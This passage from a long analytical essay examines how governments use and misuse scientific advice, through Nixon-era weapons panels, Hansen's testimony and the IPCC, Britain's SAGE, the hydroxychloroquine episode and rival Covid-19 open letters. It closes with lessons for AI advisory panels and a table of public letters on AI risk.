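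Foster told senators in 1970 that an expert panel had found that Safeguard would "do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". Two panel members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote that they had reached no such conclusion. Goldberger testified that the system was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense however you looked at it. When the Pentagon released the report, it showed that the panel thought American missiles could be protected more cost-effectively, and had not agreed on whether Safeguard would work against China. By then the Senate had approved the first two sites, with the Vice President casting the deciding vote.

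Nixon's plan for a supersonic airliner produced a similar dispute. In 1969 a panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended ending government support for the aircraft. Nixon kept the report secret and went ahead. The project's director then assured Congress that the government's scientific authorities saw no evidence of likely significant harm to the environment.

DuBridge had privately advised against the supersonic transport, but now backed it. "I am a soldier," he told a congressman (Primack and von Hippel, *The Supersonic Transport*). Garwin accepted invitations to testify and based his criticisms on public sources. He told Congress that the plane would be as loud at take-off as 50 jumbo jets. He compared himself to a lawyer, who can serve many clients in turn if he keeps their secrets (von Hippel and Primack, 1972). In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against more funding,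 and the project ended four months later.

Primack and von Hippel concluded from these and other cases that scientists' public work affected the outcomes much more than their confidential advice. However, they chose controversies that had already become national debates, where public argument was bound to matter. That choice excluded any bad weapon that a secret memo had quietly stopped. The committee did stop some weapons. For example, Eisenhower had turned down an early missile defence system after consulting the committee.

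### "We've been fired"

In the autumn of 1972, the members met to discuss how to improve their relations with the president and learned that the committee was finished. Guyford Stever, director of the National Science Foundation, arrived late and met the physicist Luis Alvarez coming out. In *Tumult*, Stever (2002) recalls Alvarez telling him, "We've been fired." Congress hardly objected when Nixon announced in January 1973 that he would also abolish the White House science office and gave many of its duties to Stever.

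Most accounts blame the committee's abolition on its members' public dissent. Stever agrees that this was the immediate reason but calls it "simplistic" as a full explanation. Since the Kennedy years, the National Security Council had taken over the military questions on which the scientists had built their reputations. Their remaining subjects, such as pollution and food, involved more economics and politics, and other White House offices also worked on them. The Vietnam War had soured relations too. Stever inherited the job of science adviser, so he had some reason to play down the quarrel, but the committee's influence had clearly been shrinking before anyone testified against Nixon.

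The scientists suffered less than Oppenheimer had, and Garwin went on advising governments for decades. The presidency lost more than they did. According to an August 1974 letter to the new president's counsel (Ford Presidential Library, 1974), most informed people thought the remaining arrangements for science advice were insufficient. Congress created a new White House science office in 1976.

### What carries over to AI

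Officials also quote AI researchers selectively. Mark Schaan told Canadian legislators that Bengio's International AI Safety Report had found no consensus, but he left out Bengio's view of what governments should do without one, much as Stimson left out the panel's first recommendation. Legislators can check such a claim in minutes because the report is public, whereas the senators who doubted Foster had to wait for the Pentagon to release its panel's report.

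The 1945 panel also gives some support to the rule Bengio defended at the UN, that his panel should make no recommendations. Compton and his colleagues made a recommendation and then disclaimed the competence to make it, but only the recommendation became famous. A report with no recommendation is harder to use in this way, although a politician can still add a slogan when launching it.

The biggest difference from AI today is that the government controlled the work on the bomb. In 1945 the American government owned the whole project, and by Stimson's account practically every physicist of standing was on it. Officials refused even to tell Truman about it while he was a senator. There could hardly be an independent expert on the bomb, and a scientist who lost his clearance could no longer do the work or see the evidence. Private companies build today's frontier AI, and Hinton, Bengio and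 Li need no government's permission to discuss it. Ottawa could stop inviting Hinton to testify, but it could not bar him from AI work the way the Atomic Energy Commission barred Oppenheimer from weapons work by revoking his clearance. Any government can still close an advisory committee, as Nixon did.

Much of the relevant information is still secret, but AI companies now hold much of it. They know how their unreleased models behave and decide which test results to publish, and the UN panel had to rely on some of their figures. In 1969 Senator William Fulbright asked the Pentagon for scientists who were neither its employees nor its contractors. A legislator today would have to ask for scientists with no such ties to the AI companies. Governments could also bring back government secrecy by classifying their own tests of dangerous models or by taking over the most advanced work.

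Modern rules give advisers more protection than Oppenheimer had, but they may not fix the most common problem Primack and von Hippel found, which was that advisers stayed silent. In *The Advisor's Dilemma* they note that advisers in their cases directly contradicted officials only when an official had misquoted them by name. Most of the others doubted that speaking out would work and feared losing their influence inside the government, and advisers who never see classified documents can have the same worries.

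## Did climate science do better by speaking through a panel?

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a climatologist who ran a NASA research institute in New York, told a US Senate committee that greenhouse gases were already changing the climate. Later that year two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and governments have since taken much of their advice on the subject from its reports. Climate science therefore allows a rough comparison between one scientist's testimony and a panel's reports.

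### One witness in a heatwave

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, concluded that the earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, and that the warming was large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". He also concluded from his computer model that the greenhouse effect was already making summer heatwaves more likely.

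People remember the testimony for its figure of 99 percent, which covered only part of this. Hansen calculated that the temperature had about a 1 percent chance of rising so much by accident, so he was 99 percent confident that the warming trend was real. He gave no percentage for its cause. He linked it to greenhouse gases by its size and pattern, such as a cooling stratosphere above a warming surface, and admitted that the details of that pattern were "at best just beginning to emerge".

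Journalists treated the two claims as one. According to a 1988 story, reprinted by the Press Herald, Hansen saw only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. He later blurred the distinction himself. In *Twenty years later* (2008), a briefing to a House committee, he put the certainty of his conclusions above 99 percent "now, as then".

The weather made the testimony famous. Washington reached 99°F (37°C) that day, a record for the date, according to Time, and much of the country was in drought. Hansen had the same credentials when he testified to the same committee seven months earlier, in November 1987, but that testimony drew little coverage, according to *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Many people also wrongly believed that he had blamed the drought on greenhouse gases, although he had told the senators that nobody could attribute a specific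 drought to them. A witness who defended him before a House subcommittee in 1989 was still correcting the mistake, in testimony published by the National Academies Press.

Many climatologists agreed that greenhouse gases would warm the planet but thought Hansen had announced the effect too early. The journal *Science* covered the dispute in an article titled "Hansen vs. the World". All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022), a post on a climate history blog, praises the article as a guide to what scientists then agreed on but regrets its title, which made a dispute about confidence look like one about the greenhouse effect itself.

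Officials may also edit the words of a scientist who testifies alone. Hansen worked for the US government, and he recounts in a draft memoir (Hansen, 2024) that White House budget officials rewrote parts of his testimony for another Senate hearing in 1989, including a passage on slowing the growth of carbon dioxide. Senator Al Gore made the episode public. The White House made these changes without the hundred or more other governments that watch one another at the IPCC.

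### How good were Hansen's projections?

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 old projections with what happened next. Hansen's middle scenario, which he had called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated the warming between 1988 and 2017 by about 54 percent.

A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by looking at forcing, roughly how much extra energy the gases trap. Forcing in Hansen's scenario grew 27 percent faster than actual forcing, especially because he assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. His model's warming per unit of forcing agreed with the observations within the margin of error. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 suggests that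 the model still ran about a fifth too warm, but that gap is within the uncertainty of the data.

The critic whose article appears as CEI's *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It’s Cracked up to Be*, from a free-market think tank, objects that Hansen had called a hotter scenario "business as usual". He did use those words to the senators, and forcing in that scenario grew almost twice as fast as in reality. A senator who took the phrase literally would have expected far too much warming. But the maps Hansen showed came from the middle scenario. He was right about the direction and the cause, and too high on the speed. (One of Hausfather's co-authors works at the institute Hansen used to run, though the team has published its code and data.)

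### How the panel writes a report

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its volunteer scientists work in three groups, covering the physical climate, the effects of climate change and ways to limit emissions. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review commissioned from the world's science academies, describes how they worked at the time.

Governments (194 in 2010) agree on the outline, elect the leaders and nominate authors. The leaders of each working group then choose the authors from those nominees and others, aiming for a mix of countries and opinions. Experts comment on the first draft, and they and the governments comment on the second. Drafts of the 2007 report drew 90,000 comments. Authors have to record a response to every comment, and review editors check that they have dealt with the serious ones, but the lead authors make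 the final decisions on their chapter.

Authors also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. In the physical science volume of 2007, "likely" meant a probability above 66 percent and "very likely" one above 90 percent. On a separate scale, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. Each term applies to a particular statement, so it is harder to transfer a figure from one claim to another, as happened with Hansen's 99 percent. But according to the InterAcademy Council, people who see only the words tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

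In the last step, which Bengio wanted to avoid at the UN panel on AI, government delegates go through each summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists in the room. This takes several days and often ends with an all-night meeting, so delegates with stamina or large teams have an advantage. The scientists can refuse any change that contradicts their chapters. The benefit is that a government can't easily disown a sentence it has approved.

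The panel was slower than Hansen to blame people for the warming. In its first report, in 1990, it judged that unequivocal detection of the greenhouse effect was probably a decade or more away. In its second, in 1995, seven years after Hansen's testimony, it found that the evidence pointed to "a discernible human influence on global climate".

### A famous physicist against the panel

The physicist Frederick Seitz attacked that finding. He had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, the American Physical Society and Rockefeller University, and was eminent for his work on the physics of solids. By 1996 he chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank that sent lawmakers pamphlets playing down global warming.

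Ben Santer, the lead author of the IPCC's chapter on detection, revised it after a meeting with governments in Madrid. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *A Major Deception on Global Warming*, Seitz (1996) accused the chapter's authors of deceiving policymakers and suggested abandoning the IPCC process. In an interview with Physics Today that August, Santer said Seitz had not contacted him or any other lead author first. Santer took responsibility for every change. He and 40 other authors and contributors replied that the IPCC's procedures required them to respond to the comments they had received.

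Seitz was right that the text had changed after the meeting, but wrong to treat this as proof of corruption. The published chapter still listed large uncertainties. However, the panel's design made the charge plausible, because an author who revises a chapter after talking to governments can look as if he is taking instructions even when he is following the rules.

In 1998 Seitz promoted what became known as the Oregon Petition, which urged the United States to reject the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. The signatories declared that there was no convincing evidence that these gases would cause catastrophic heating. Seitz signed the covering letter, reprinted with *Research Review of Global Warming Evidence*, as past president of the National Academy of Sciences. The organisers enclosed a manuscript laid out almost exactly like an article in the Academy's journal.

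In April, the Academy's governing council disowned the mailing in its *Statement of the Council of the NAS Regarding Global Change Petition* (1998). The council said that the Academy had nothing to do with the petition and that neither its journal nor any other peer-reviewed journal had published the manuscript. It also cited an expert study from the academies, which concluded that global warming merited "prompt responses" despite considerable uncertainty. One council member, Edward David, who had been President Nixon's science adviser, abstained.

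This was a better answer than setting the council's prestige against a former president's, because readers could check the facts about the journal and look up the study. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, had announced in its *Climate Watch Brief* (1998) that more than 15,000 scientists, including a former Academy president, were urging rejection of the treaty. In May it complained that activists had recruited the Academy to "block open discussion".

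### Why the signatures settled nothing

Seitz's letter offered recipients extra cards for their colleagues, so nobody knows how many scientists saw the petition and didn't sign it. The 15,000 signatures could therefore represent the views of most American scientists or of a tiny minority. The organisers also accepted people from any field of science, and few of the signers had studied the climate.

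The wording also let people sign for different reasons. One signer might have expected a good deal of warming but doubted that it would be catastrophic, while another might have thought the treaty too expensive, which is an economic question. The total didn't show how many people had signed for each reason.

Supporters of the treaty cited numbers of scientists too. Capitalism Magazine's *More Than 15,000 Scientists Protest Kyoto Accord* (1998) set the signatures against a much-quoted "consensus of 2500 climate scientists". Such totals are also misleading. The IPCC's 2007 report had about 450 lead authors, 800 contributing authors and another 2,500 expert reviewers, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011). Reviewers comment on a draft, and some of them think it is wrong.

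Psychologists have since tested whether numbers like these persuade the public, but the numbers can't help anyone judge the evidence. Unlike a signature on a card, the IPCC's written comments and responses can contain errors that someone later finds and corrects, as its worst mistake showed.

### The glaciers and the 2010 review

The 2007 volume on the effects of climate change stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the earth kept warming at the current rate. The source was a report by the campaign group WWF. The date was wrong, and the error became a scandal in early 2010, soon after someone released private emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia and elsewhere. Polls in Britain and the United States recorded falling confidence in climate science.

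The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review. Its twelve-member committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, spent four months reviewing the IPCC's procedures, not the science. The IPCC had kept all the review comments, so the committee could trace the mistake. One reviewer had spotted that two adjacent sentences contradicted each other. Another, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, had pointed out that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and named papers on the subject. The authors replied that they could not get the papers, and the review editors let this pass.

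Politicians were not to blame for the error. The Indian government had called the claim "very drastic" in its comments on the draft summary and asked for it to be referenced or deleted. The date did not appear in the final summary but stayed in the chapter.

The committee judged the IPCC's work successful overall but found weaknesses well beyond the glacier error. Authors had attached "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute. They had seldom labelled sources that lacked peer review, though the rules required it. The panel had no formal criteria for choosing authors, and scientists in developing countries complained that their governments sometimes nominated people for political reasons. The committee also warned the panel's leaders that advocacy "can only hurt IPCC's credibility". Researchers have since tested that belief in experiments.

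The IPCC responded mostly at a meeting in Abu Dhabi in May 2011, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin covered.

| What the committee advised | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| An executive committee with three independent members | Created one from its own office-holders |
| An elected executive director | Kept an appointed head of the secretariat |
| Formal criteria for choosing authors | Added aims, including a range of views and a mix of newcomers and veterans, and told leaders to report on how far they met them |
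| Enforced labels on sources without peer review | Dropped the labels and told authors to give priority to peer-reviewed work |
| A strict policy on conflicts of interest | Adopted one, but delegates struck out an explicit duty to disclose work on a government delegation |
| Written comments from governments before they meet to approve a summary | Clarified its existing practice and kept line-by-line approval |

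The IPCC also adopted a procedure for correcting errors and common guidance on uncertainty. The InterAcademy Council welcomed the result. Climate Audit's *IPCC Sabotages an Interacademy Recommendation* (2011), a post on a blog critical of the panel, accused it of gutting the proposal for outside members. That complaint is fair, because the IPCC accepted most of the advice on how scientists should work but resisted the advice that would have given outsiders a share of control.

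### Success or failure?

The panel's defenders can point out that its central finding, that people are warming the planet, no longer depends on anyone's reputation. The finding survived Hansen's projection running too warm, Seitz's attack on Santer by name, and the glacier error that embarrassed the whole organisation. The Dutch environmental agency that examined the 2007 report concluded that its key findings still stood. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that each of the first four assessments is credited with a key role in advancing the climate treaty negotiations. On this view the IPCC did its job, which was to inform governments, not to make them act.

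Critics who call the IPCC a failure point to yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, which are now more than 50 percent higher than in 1990. Governments were not simply waiting for better evidence. Nathaniel Rich recounts in *Losing Earth* (2018) that the leaders of seven rich countries resolved in 1979 to reduce carbon emissions, nine years before the IPCC existed. In 1989, before the panel's first report, delegates from more than 60 nations met in the Netherlands to work towards a binding treaty, and the United States declined to lead. In 2008 Hansen still saw a wide gap between what scientists understood and what policymakers knew.

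The panel has also become slower, and its member governments can now delay its advice as well as edit it. They have failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the next three reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three in time for a UN review of climate action that ends in late 2028, but others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want at least some of them later. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out the case for a slower pace, which is that authors started work only in August 2025 and scientists should not have to rush to fit a political timetable.

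On 4 December 2026 the governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the decision on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. By his reckoning, at least one report will now probably come too late. Some of the governments asking for more time may have good reasons, but a country that does not want to face a finding in 2028 gains more from delaying the report than it could from softening the wording. Governments cannot delay the UN's AI panel in the same way.

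The success view is stronger on what governments know than on what they do, where the failure view is more convincing. Boswell's distinction explains much of this difference, since she expects expertise to count for less in disputes over interests. Cutting emissions raises the question of who pays, and climate scientists have no special authority to answer it. Nobody can say how fast emissions would have grown without the IPCC. But governments relying on Hansen's testimony alone would have had a projection that ran 54 percent too warm and a 99 percent figure that reporters had attached to the wrong claim.

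## What happened when ministers said they were following the science on Covid-19?

The IPCC can take years to write a report, but in early 2020 governments needed advice about a new virus within days. British ministers already had a procedure for calling in experts. The American and French presidents took an interest in the same celebrated microbiologist, and by the autumn groups of professors were collecting signatures for opposing policies.

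### How SAGE worked

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is a committee that the British government convenes in a crisis. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, co-chaired it during the pandemic. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, most of them unpaid. The fullest account of its work is Hallett (2025), *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which was led by the retired judge Heather Hallett.

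Vallance and Whitty, not ministers, drew up the first list of experts. They were in a hurry and tended to pick people they knew, and Vallance later admitted that doing so was a risk to diversity. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, complained that Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group that modelled the epidemic.

After each meeting, officials wrote up a single agreed view and left minority opinions out of the minutes. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, defended this because he thought a prime minister faced with several opinions would ask which expert to believe and let that one person's view settle the matter. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, thought that hearing only one view gave ministers too few options. Hallett mostly sides with Van-Tam, but she wants future minutes to record how confident the group is and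 why it is unsure.

Perhaps without knowing it, ministers also influenced the scientists they would soon say they were following. John Edmunds, another modeller, recalled that his group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail in early March because he could not tell whether such measures were "politically acceptable".

### Following advice that nobody could read

Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Vallance thought they meant to show that they were listening to scientists. Arlene Foster, then First Minister of Northern Ireland, called the idea "something of a comfort blanket". Robin Swann, who was health minister there, still defends it, saying that politicians considered the advice and then made the decisions themselves.

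In those weeks hardly anyone outside government could look up the scientific advice. Officials had always withheld SAGE's minutes until a crisis ended. They released a first batch of papers on 20 March, three days before the lockdown, and a second on 30 March. They named the participants on 4 May and published the minutes on 29 May, nearly ten weeks into the lockdown. By then David King, a former chief scientific adviser, had set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, mainly because of the secrecy.

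Hallett concludes that "following the science" blurred the boundary between advice and policy and obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions. It also implied that scientists held one fixed view. Whitty thought the phrase could mislead because ministers were also weighing the economy, politics and what was practical, as he thought they should. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told the Inquiry that he had seen the limits of the "mantra" after a conversation with Whitty on 28 February 2020, but his ministers kept repeating it for weeks.

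Ministers could also go wrong by following the advice. In early March Whitty and Vallance preferred to delay a lockdown, partly because they expected people to tire of the rules. Hallett found that this theory "had no grounding in behavioural science", in a passage Philip Ball quotes in The New World. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter in mid-March asking the government for its evidence. Modelling cited in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* suggests that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July.

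Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, accuses Hallett of glossing over the experts' mistakes. He says they were "completely wrong" on most of the big questions at the start of 2020, according to BBC News. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain more narrowly that she never explains why the advisers' assumptions went unchallenged. Part of the reason is probably that few people could see those assumptions. The letter about fatigue shows that outsiders were willing to challenge an assumption once they heard of it.

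### When the advice became public

By the autumn ministers had stopped following SAGE. On 21 September the group advised them to consider a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down, but Johnson declined. Officials published the advice on 12 October, hours after he had announced weaker restrictions, and the next day the opposition leader, Keir Starmer, called for a circuit breaker. The three-week delay in publication was long for an epidemic, but voters could now see the gap between the advice and the policy. A national lockdown began on 5 November. Hallett thinks an earlier circuit breaker might have shortened or even prevented it.

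The government published the papers of SAGE, its scientific advisory group, but not the Treasury's, so people could easily believe that scientists alone were deciding. One unpublished Treasury briefing, from September 2020, called a short "circuit breaker" lockdown "catastrophic" without estimating the economic cost of not having one.

At the end of October, ministers again used the modellers' work, justifying the November lockdown partly with draft worst-case scenarios, which describe how bad things could get if nobody acted. Newspapers and some politicians treated these scenarios as forecasts and attacked the modellers when the numbers did not come true.

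Some of the hostility was much worse. Two men accosted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. People threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government without pay, received death threats and does not know whether she would do it again. Hallett suggests that the phrase "following the science" might have contributed to the abuse by implying that scientists had dictated the rules, which is plausible, but she has no direct evidence.

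Publishing SAGE's advice probably contributed to the abuse too. Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supports SAGE, told the Inquiry that it led to more abuse, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. Whitty still wants governments to publish scientific advice by default, but he worries about printing names. Without names, outsiders can't tell whether two universities dominate a committee.

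In the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), officials promised to review advisers' terms and support by 2027. They were more guarded about publishing advice, writing that a future government would weigh the risks of sharing it against factors that include "public opinion". Ministers could use that wording to hold back advice simply because it would make them unpopular.

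### Raoult and hydroxychloroquine

Didier Raoult was already well known in government. He ran a large infectious disease institute in Marseille, had helped to discover giant viruses, and had put his name to more than two thousand papers. On 16 March 2020 his team posted a study of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, and four days later it appeared in a journal whose editor-in-chief was a co-author. The study had 36 patients, of whom 20 took the drug and 16 did not, so Fortune gives its size as 36 and Nature's *Controversial COVID study that promoted unproven treatment retracted after four-year saga* gives it as 20.

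Gautret, Lagier and colleagues (2020), in *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, found no virus after six days in 14 of 20 treated patients, against 2 of 16 untreated ones. All six patients who also took azithromycin, an antibiotic, tested clear. But the team had left six of the original 26 treated patients out of the count. Three of those had gone into intensive care, one had died, one had left hospital and one had stopped because of nausea. The team also did not assign patients at random. The untreated patients were at other hospitals or had refused the drug.

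All of this was in the paper, so any competent reader could find it. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who looks for errors in published research, listed the problems on her blog on 24 March, but politicians and regulators did not wait for such checks.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | President Trump tweets that the drug and azithromycin together could be one of the "biggest game changers" in the history of medicine |
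| 26 March | France lets hospital doctors give the drug to seriously ill patients |
| 28 March | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises emergency use in hospitals |
| 9 April | President Macron visits Raoult in Marseille |
| 22 May | *The Lancet* publishes a study of 96,000 patients that links the drug to more deaths |
| 27 May | France withdraws its permission |
| 4 June | Three authors of the *Lancet* study retract it because they cannot verify the data |
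| 5 June | The organisers of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announce that the drug does not save lives |
| 15 June | The FDA revokes its authorisation |

The FDA acted twelve days after Raoult's team posted the study. It had laboratory results and reports of individual cases, but no large randomised trial. Macron had already put Raoult on his council of scientific advisers, although Raoult soon stopped attending. Macron never recommended the drug, but he did endorse Raoult, calling him a great scientist on French radio a few days after visiting him.

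France changed its policy on hydroxychloroquine for a bad reason. The health minister ordered a review after the *Lancet* study came out, but the study's data came from a small company, Surgisphere, that would not let auditors see them. Raoult's paper was poor, but readers could see its flaws.

The RECOVERY trial settled the question of whether hydroxychloroquine helped patients in hospital with Covid-19. Peter Horby, who also chaired one of the British government's advisory committees, led the trial with Martin Landray. They randomly assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27 percent of the patients assigned to the drug and 25 percent of those assigned to usual care had died, a difference small enough to be chance. A World Health Organization trial found no benefit either. Britain got this answer in under three months because doctors there had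 mostly given the drug inside a trial. In the United States, emergency authorisation and the excitement around it made it harder for researchers to recruit patients willing to risk not getting the drug.

The journal took far longer to correct itself. Retraction Watch (2020) reported in July that an outside expert the journal had asked to review the paper wrote that its results "do not justify any conclusion at all", but the editors left it in place. The publisher, Elsevier, retracted it on 17 December 2024. Health Policy Watch's *Publisher Retracts Controversial COVID-19 Treatment Study* (2025) lists concerns about ethics and the treatment of participants, and doubts that three of the paper's authors had raised about its methods and conclusions. A few weeks before the retraction, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., soon to be US health secretary, was still accusing the FDA of suppressing the drug.

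### Two open letters

On 20 September 2020 Johnson held a video call on whether the government should intervene. Sunetra Gupta, a theoretical epidemiologist at Oxford, submitted a briefing note that proposed protecting vulnerable people while everyone else built up immunity, an idea most of the public had not yet heard of. The attendance list in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023) includes Gupta and Carl Heneghan, another critic of lockdowns, as well as Edmunds, Vallance and Whitty. Anders Tegnell, who directed Sweden's light restrictions, also joined. He said the government should act and called it a myth that Sweden had done nothing.

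Two weeks later, on 4 October, Gupta signed the *Great Barrington Declaration* (2020) with Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Jay Bhattacharya, a physician and health economist at Stanford. They argued that lockdowns were causing lasting harm, especially to children and poorer people, and that people at low risk should live normally. Those people would catch the virus until the population reached herd immunity, the point at which the rate of new infections is stable. They called this approach "Focused Protection".

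The Great Barrington Declaration emphasised its authors' credentials. It begins "As infectious disease epidemiologists and public health scientists" and lists more than forty co-signers under a heading for medical scientists and practitioners, including professors of finance, philosophy and human geography. Michael Levitt's entry mentions his Nobel Prize in chemistry. Members of the public could sign online and tick a box to call themselves doctors or scientists. The declaration had about 937,000 signatures by August 2023, but the early signatories included a "Dr. Johnny Bananas", according to Common Dreams (2020).

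The Great Barrington Declaration did not offer a plan that others could test. It said that "a comprehensive and detailed list of measures" could protect the old, including those who live with younger relatives, but it did not supply the list or cite any studies. It also left out a caveat from Gupta's note to Johnson, that "we cannot measure how close we are" to the herd immunity threshold.

On 5 October Alex Azar, the US health secretary, and Scott Atlas, a neuroradiologist advising Trump on the pandemic, met the three authors, whom they had invited, according to The Hill's *Trump health official meets with doctors pushing herd immunity*. Azar wrote afterwards that he had heard "strong reinforcement" of the administration's strategy. Three days before the meeting he had denied to Congress that the administration was pursuing herd immunity, as Clyburn and Raskin (2020) reminded him in *Letter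 to the Honorable Alex Azar*. Atlas and Bhattacharya had been allies since the spring, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by KFF. Azar and Atlas therefore knew what they would hear, whereas Johnson had both sides on his call. Their meeting is a clear case of Boswell's substantiating use.

The other side replied in *The Lancet* in mid-October with the John Snow Memorandum. Its 31 authors included Sridhar and Rochelle Walensky, a Harvard professor of medicine. Eighty researchers signed at the start and several thousand later. They called the herd immunity plan "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence" and wanted governments to suppress the virus until vaccines arrived. They cited studies that readers could check, but they also claimed a "scientific consensus" in the title, which a list of signatures cannot show.

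Some opponents attacked the authors' standing. Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote to his colleague Anthony Fauci on 8 October about "three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a quick published "take down" of their premises. The three were professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, so they were not fringe by the usual measures. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who had also criticised lockdowns, later found that a little under half of the leading signatories on each side were among the most cited scientists in their fields. A minister who wanted to defer to eminent scientists could therefore have chosen either letter.

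The case for letting infections spread depended largely on how soon a vaccine would come. The Great Barrington Declaration warned that keeping restrictions in place until then would cause "irreparable damage". Britain began vaccinating on 8 December 2020, nine weeks after the Declaration was signed, starting with the old people whom Focused Protection was meant to shield. Deliberately letting infections spread that autumn would have exposed those people just before they could be vaccinated. Nobody knew the date in October, but the John Snow Memorandum predicted vaccines within months.

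The Declaration's supporters have a better case on the harm done by restrictions. The Inquiry found that governments had not adequately considered the effects on vulnerable and disadvantaged groups. Magness goes much further in *Great Barrington, 5 Years On*, claiming that lockdowns did little, if anything, to stop the spread. Hallett concluded that lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives", though she also blamed governments for letting the situation get bad enough to need them.

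### From signatories to officials

Signatories of each letter later held office. Walensky ran the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from January 2021. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in April 2025, and by July 2026 he was also acting director of the CDC. Kulldorff chaired the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines for part of 2025, then took a post in the health department. Cody Meissner, who co-signed the Declaration, joined the same committee.

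The argument has since shifted to conduct in office. Bhattacharya accused Fauci of abusing his position of power during the pandemic, according to CBS News' *Acting CDC director says Fauci "abused the place of power"* (2026). Howard's *An Eponym for Scientific Censorship in America* (2026) accuses Bhattacharya of censoring scientists after he spent years giving talks about free speech.

They also dispute who damaged public trust, which fell in American surveys. Bhattacharya told a House committee in March 2026 that it fell because people felt "the science wasn't working for people". A group of current and recent NIH staff replied that he had undermined it himself by spreading disinformation (27 UNIHTED, 2026, *Declining Trust in NIH*). In September Bhattacharya proposed an overhaul of research to win trust back, including new money for young scientists (Etzel, 2026, *NIH director proposes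 overhaul of research to boost public trust*).

In October 2020 Bhattacharya was an outsider, and any scientist could attack his claims without much risk. He now runs the NIH, the world's largest public funder of medical research. American researchers who want to test whether Focused Protection, the strategy he co-wrote, would have worked may have to ask his agency for the money, just as critics of lockdowns had to apply to Collins's NIH in 2020.

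## Do famous signatures change public opinion or policy?

Several people who signed the rival Covid-19 letters later held office, but that doesn't show the letters persuaded anyone. A public letter might change public opinion, what officials discuss or the law, and it can change one without the others. Hinton and Bengio backed SB 1047, and most voters in a national poll agreed with them, but Newsom still vetoed it.

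### Five letters about AI

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published the first of the big AI letters in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that May. The institute organised a statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and researchers published two letters on oversight in autumn 2026.

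| Letter | Who signed | What they asked for | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others | A pause of at least six months in training models stronger than GPT-4, by government moratorium if necessary | Some members of the European Parliament replied and asked for a summit. No moratorium |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among more than 350 at first | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Britain's prime minister said his government was looking at it carefully. The president of the European Commission quoted it |
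| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon, among many others | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No ban. Two members of Congress proposed one eleven months later |
| Evaluators letter, September 2026 | Hinton, Russell, Narayanan and more than 100 others | Independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company, on five conditions | The White House later set a date for companies to hire outside auditors |
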